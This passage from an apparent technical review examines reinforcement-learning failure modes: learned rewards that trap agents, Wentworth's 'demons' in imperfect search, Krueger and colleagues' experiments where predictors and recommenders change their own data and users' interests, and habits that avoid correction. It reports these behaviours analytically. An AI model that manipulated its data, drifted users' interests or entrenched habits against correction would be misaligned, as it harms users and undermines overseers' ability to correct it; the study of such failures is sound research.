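Their example has three states. The agent receives a reward of 0 in the common state, −1 in the middle state, and a large reward *M* in the goal state. From the common state, it has only a small probability of moving to the middle state at each step. From the middle state, it can either stay there for any number of steps or go straight to the goal, which leads back to the common state.

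Let *M* be 20 and the small probability 1/15. A round trip takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. The middle state has a value of about 16.8 relative to the common state, because the goal is only one step away. With *c* = 0.13, the learned reward averages about 1.31 per step for staying in the middle state and 1.24 for making round trips. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. If *M* is 1,000 and the probability is 1/1000, the same thing happens with *c* just above 0.2%.

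Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common method of learning rewards from preferences can produce this error. The method assumes that people comparing single moves judge only the immediate reward. If they also consider where each move leads, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. Comparing longer sequences of moves would give a mixture of reward and value.

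The theorems about severe failure cover only this three-state problem. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can't revisit rewarding states often but can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them. The value function in the example is exactly right, so better value learning would not help.

### Feedback loops inside the search

In *Demons in Imperfect Search*, Wentworth describes how runaway feedback can arise in local search. Gradient descent is like a ball rolling down a hilly landscape, responding only to the slope under it, so bumps beside its path can steer it. If one kind of bump steers the ball towards places where bumps of that kind are larger, it gains more influence over the ball's path, and kinds that steer better displace the others. Wentworth calls the resulting patterns demons.

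He gives examples from outside machine learning. Some genes bias reproduction so that offspring are more likely to inherit them, even when this harms the species. Managers may choose actions that make them look good instead of actions that earn money, and some of these choices change how the company evaluates managers, making it even easier to look good.

One reader asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local minimum. Wentworth replied that the difference is selection among competing bumps. Another reader pointed out that a training program can restart or return to a saved checkpoint, so a demon can delay it but can't trap it permanently. An agent acting in the world, however, may lose resources it can't get back.

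*Tessellating Hills* tests the idea with gradient descent on an artificial landscape. A constant slope pulls one coordinate upwards. Each of 16 other coordinates has a repeating pattern of hills that gets stronger as the coordinate grows. A pattern that tends to push the search further along its own coordinate therefore strengthens itself. For about 2,500 steps, the main coordinate rose steadily while the others wandered. Then a combination of patterns grew rapidly, and after about 4,000 steps the search was stuck in a valley.

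The model's developer conceded that it is contrived and provides little evidence about how common demons are. A reader reproduced the effect with a single pattern, which suggests that competition between patterns isn't necessary. The pull on the main coordinate stays constant while the hills get steeper, so the first pattern to catch the search may be enough to stop it. Another reader's run with 1,000 dimensions also seemed to be approaching a minimum.

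In the experiment, the search strengthens the pattern that misdirects it. But this loop eventually halts progress, so the experiment is better evidence of errors becoming entrenched than of behaviour becoming ever more effective at the wrong goal.

### Incentives to change the data

A predictor can reduce its error by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. In one version of a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature *X* is 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*, and the true probability is ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ)*X*. Retraining converges to θ = 0.25, where the prediction is exactly right and the average squared error is 0.1875. At θ = 1/3 the prediction is slightly wrong, but the error is only 0.1833 because the coin has become more biased. Retraining does not find this lower error because it treats each round's data as fixed, much as a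 semi-gradient update treats its target as fixed.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask when a learner will exploit such opportunities. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and revealed if enough training would lead the learner to act on it.

In their first test, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the intended answer is always zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error, but removes the randomness from the other number at the next step. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this. Large populations of models often did when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.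 Models that made the wrong prediction had lower errors later, so they were more likely to be copied.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. The agent's discount factor is zero, so it should always defect. Yet Q-learning with ε = 0.1 cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. If the previous action were random, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2. But an ε-greedy agent usually repeats its last action, so it often defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its value estimates for the two actions can then stay close together. The agent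 did not bootstrap or look ahead, but its influence on its own data made it act as if it were planning ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could change both its users' interests and who kept using it. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests drift further. The simulation included this drift by design, so the results are evidence only about how fast and how far interests drifted. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own changes, largely solved the problem in the two small tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

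Q-learning by itself chooses actions for their estimated reward, not to make its predictions more accurate, and it gets no reward for a low TD error. The danger arises when an outer process keeps the learners with the best measured results, since that process can favour learners that changed the data.

### Habits that avoid correction

Some alignment researchers argue that an agent can preserve a habit without any outer selection, because its habits determine what it experiences and it may never have the experiences that would change them. Suppose a chess program has learned to protect its king, and its trainers now reward it only for marching the king towards the enemy pawns. If this takes three moves in a row, each of which the program makes 1% of the time, it succeeds in about one attempt in a million and gets no reward to learn from until it first succeeds.

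The robot that settled for the stairwell shows that this can happen, and Gopalan and Thoppe's traps show that a little exploration doesn't always prevent it. But designers can interrupt the loop by adding demonstrations or starting some episodes close to the reward.

Another reply is that training does not tend to make a protected habit stronger or more skilful. If a racing boat makes a loop before it crosses the finishing line and wins, the win reinforces the loop along with everything else the boat did. But if faster wins earn more reward, training favours shorter loops over more elaborate ones. The habit may survive for a long time, though further training improves it only where that also increases the reward.

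An agent that deliberately avoided correction would also need to predict how new experience would change its parameters. Q-learning's targets contain only rewards and the estimated values of later states, so the agent isn't trained to protect its current estimates for their own sake.
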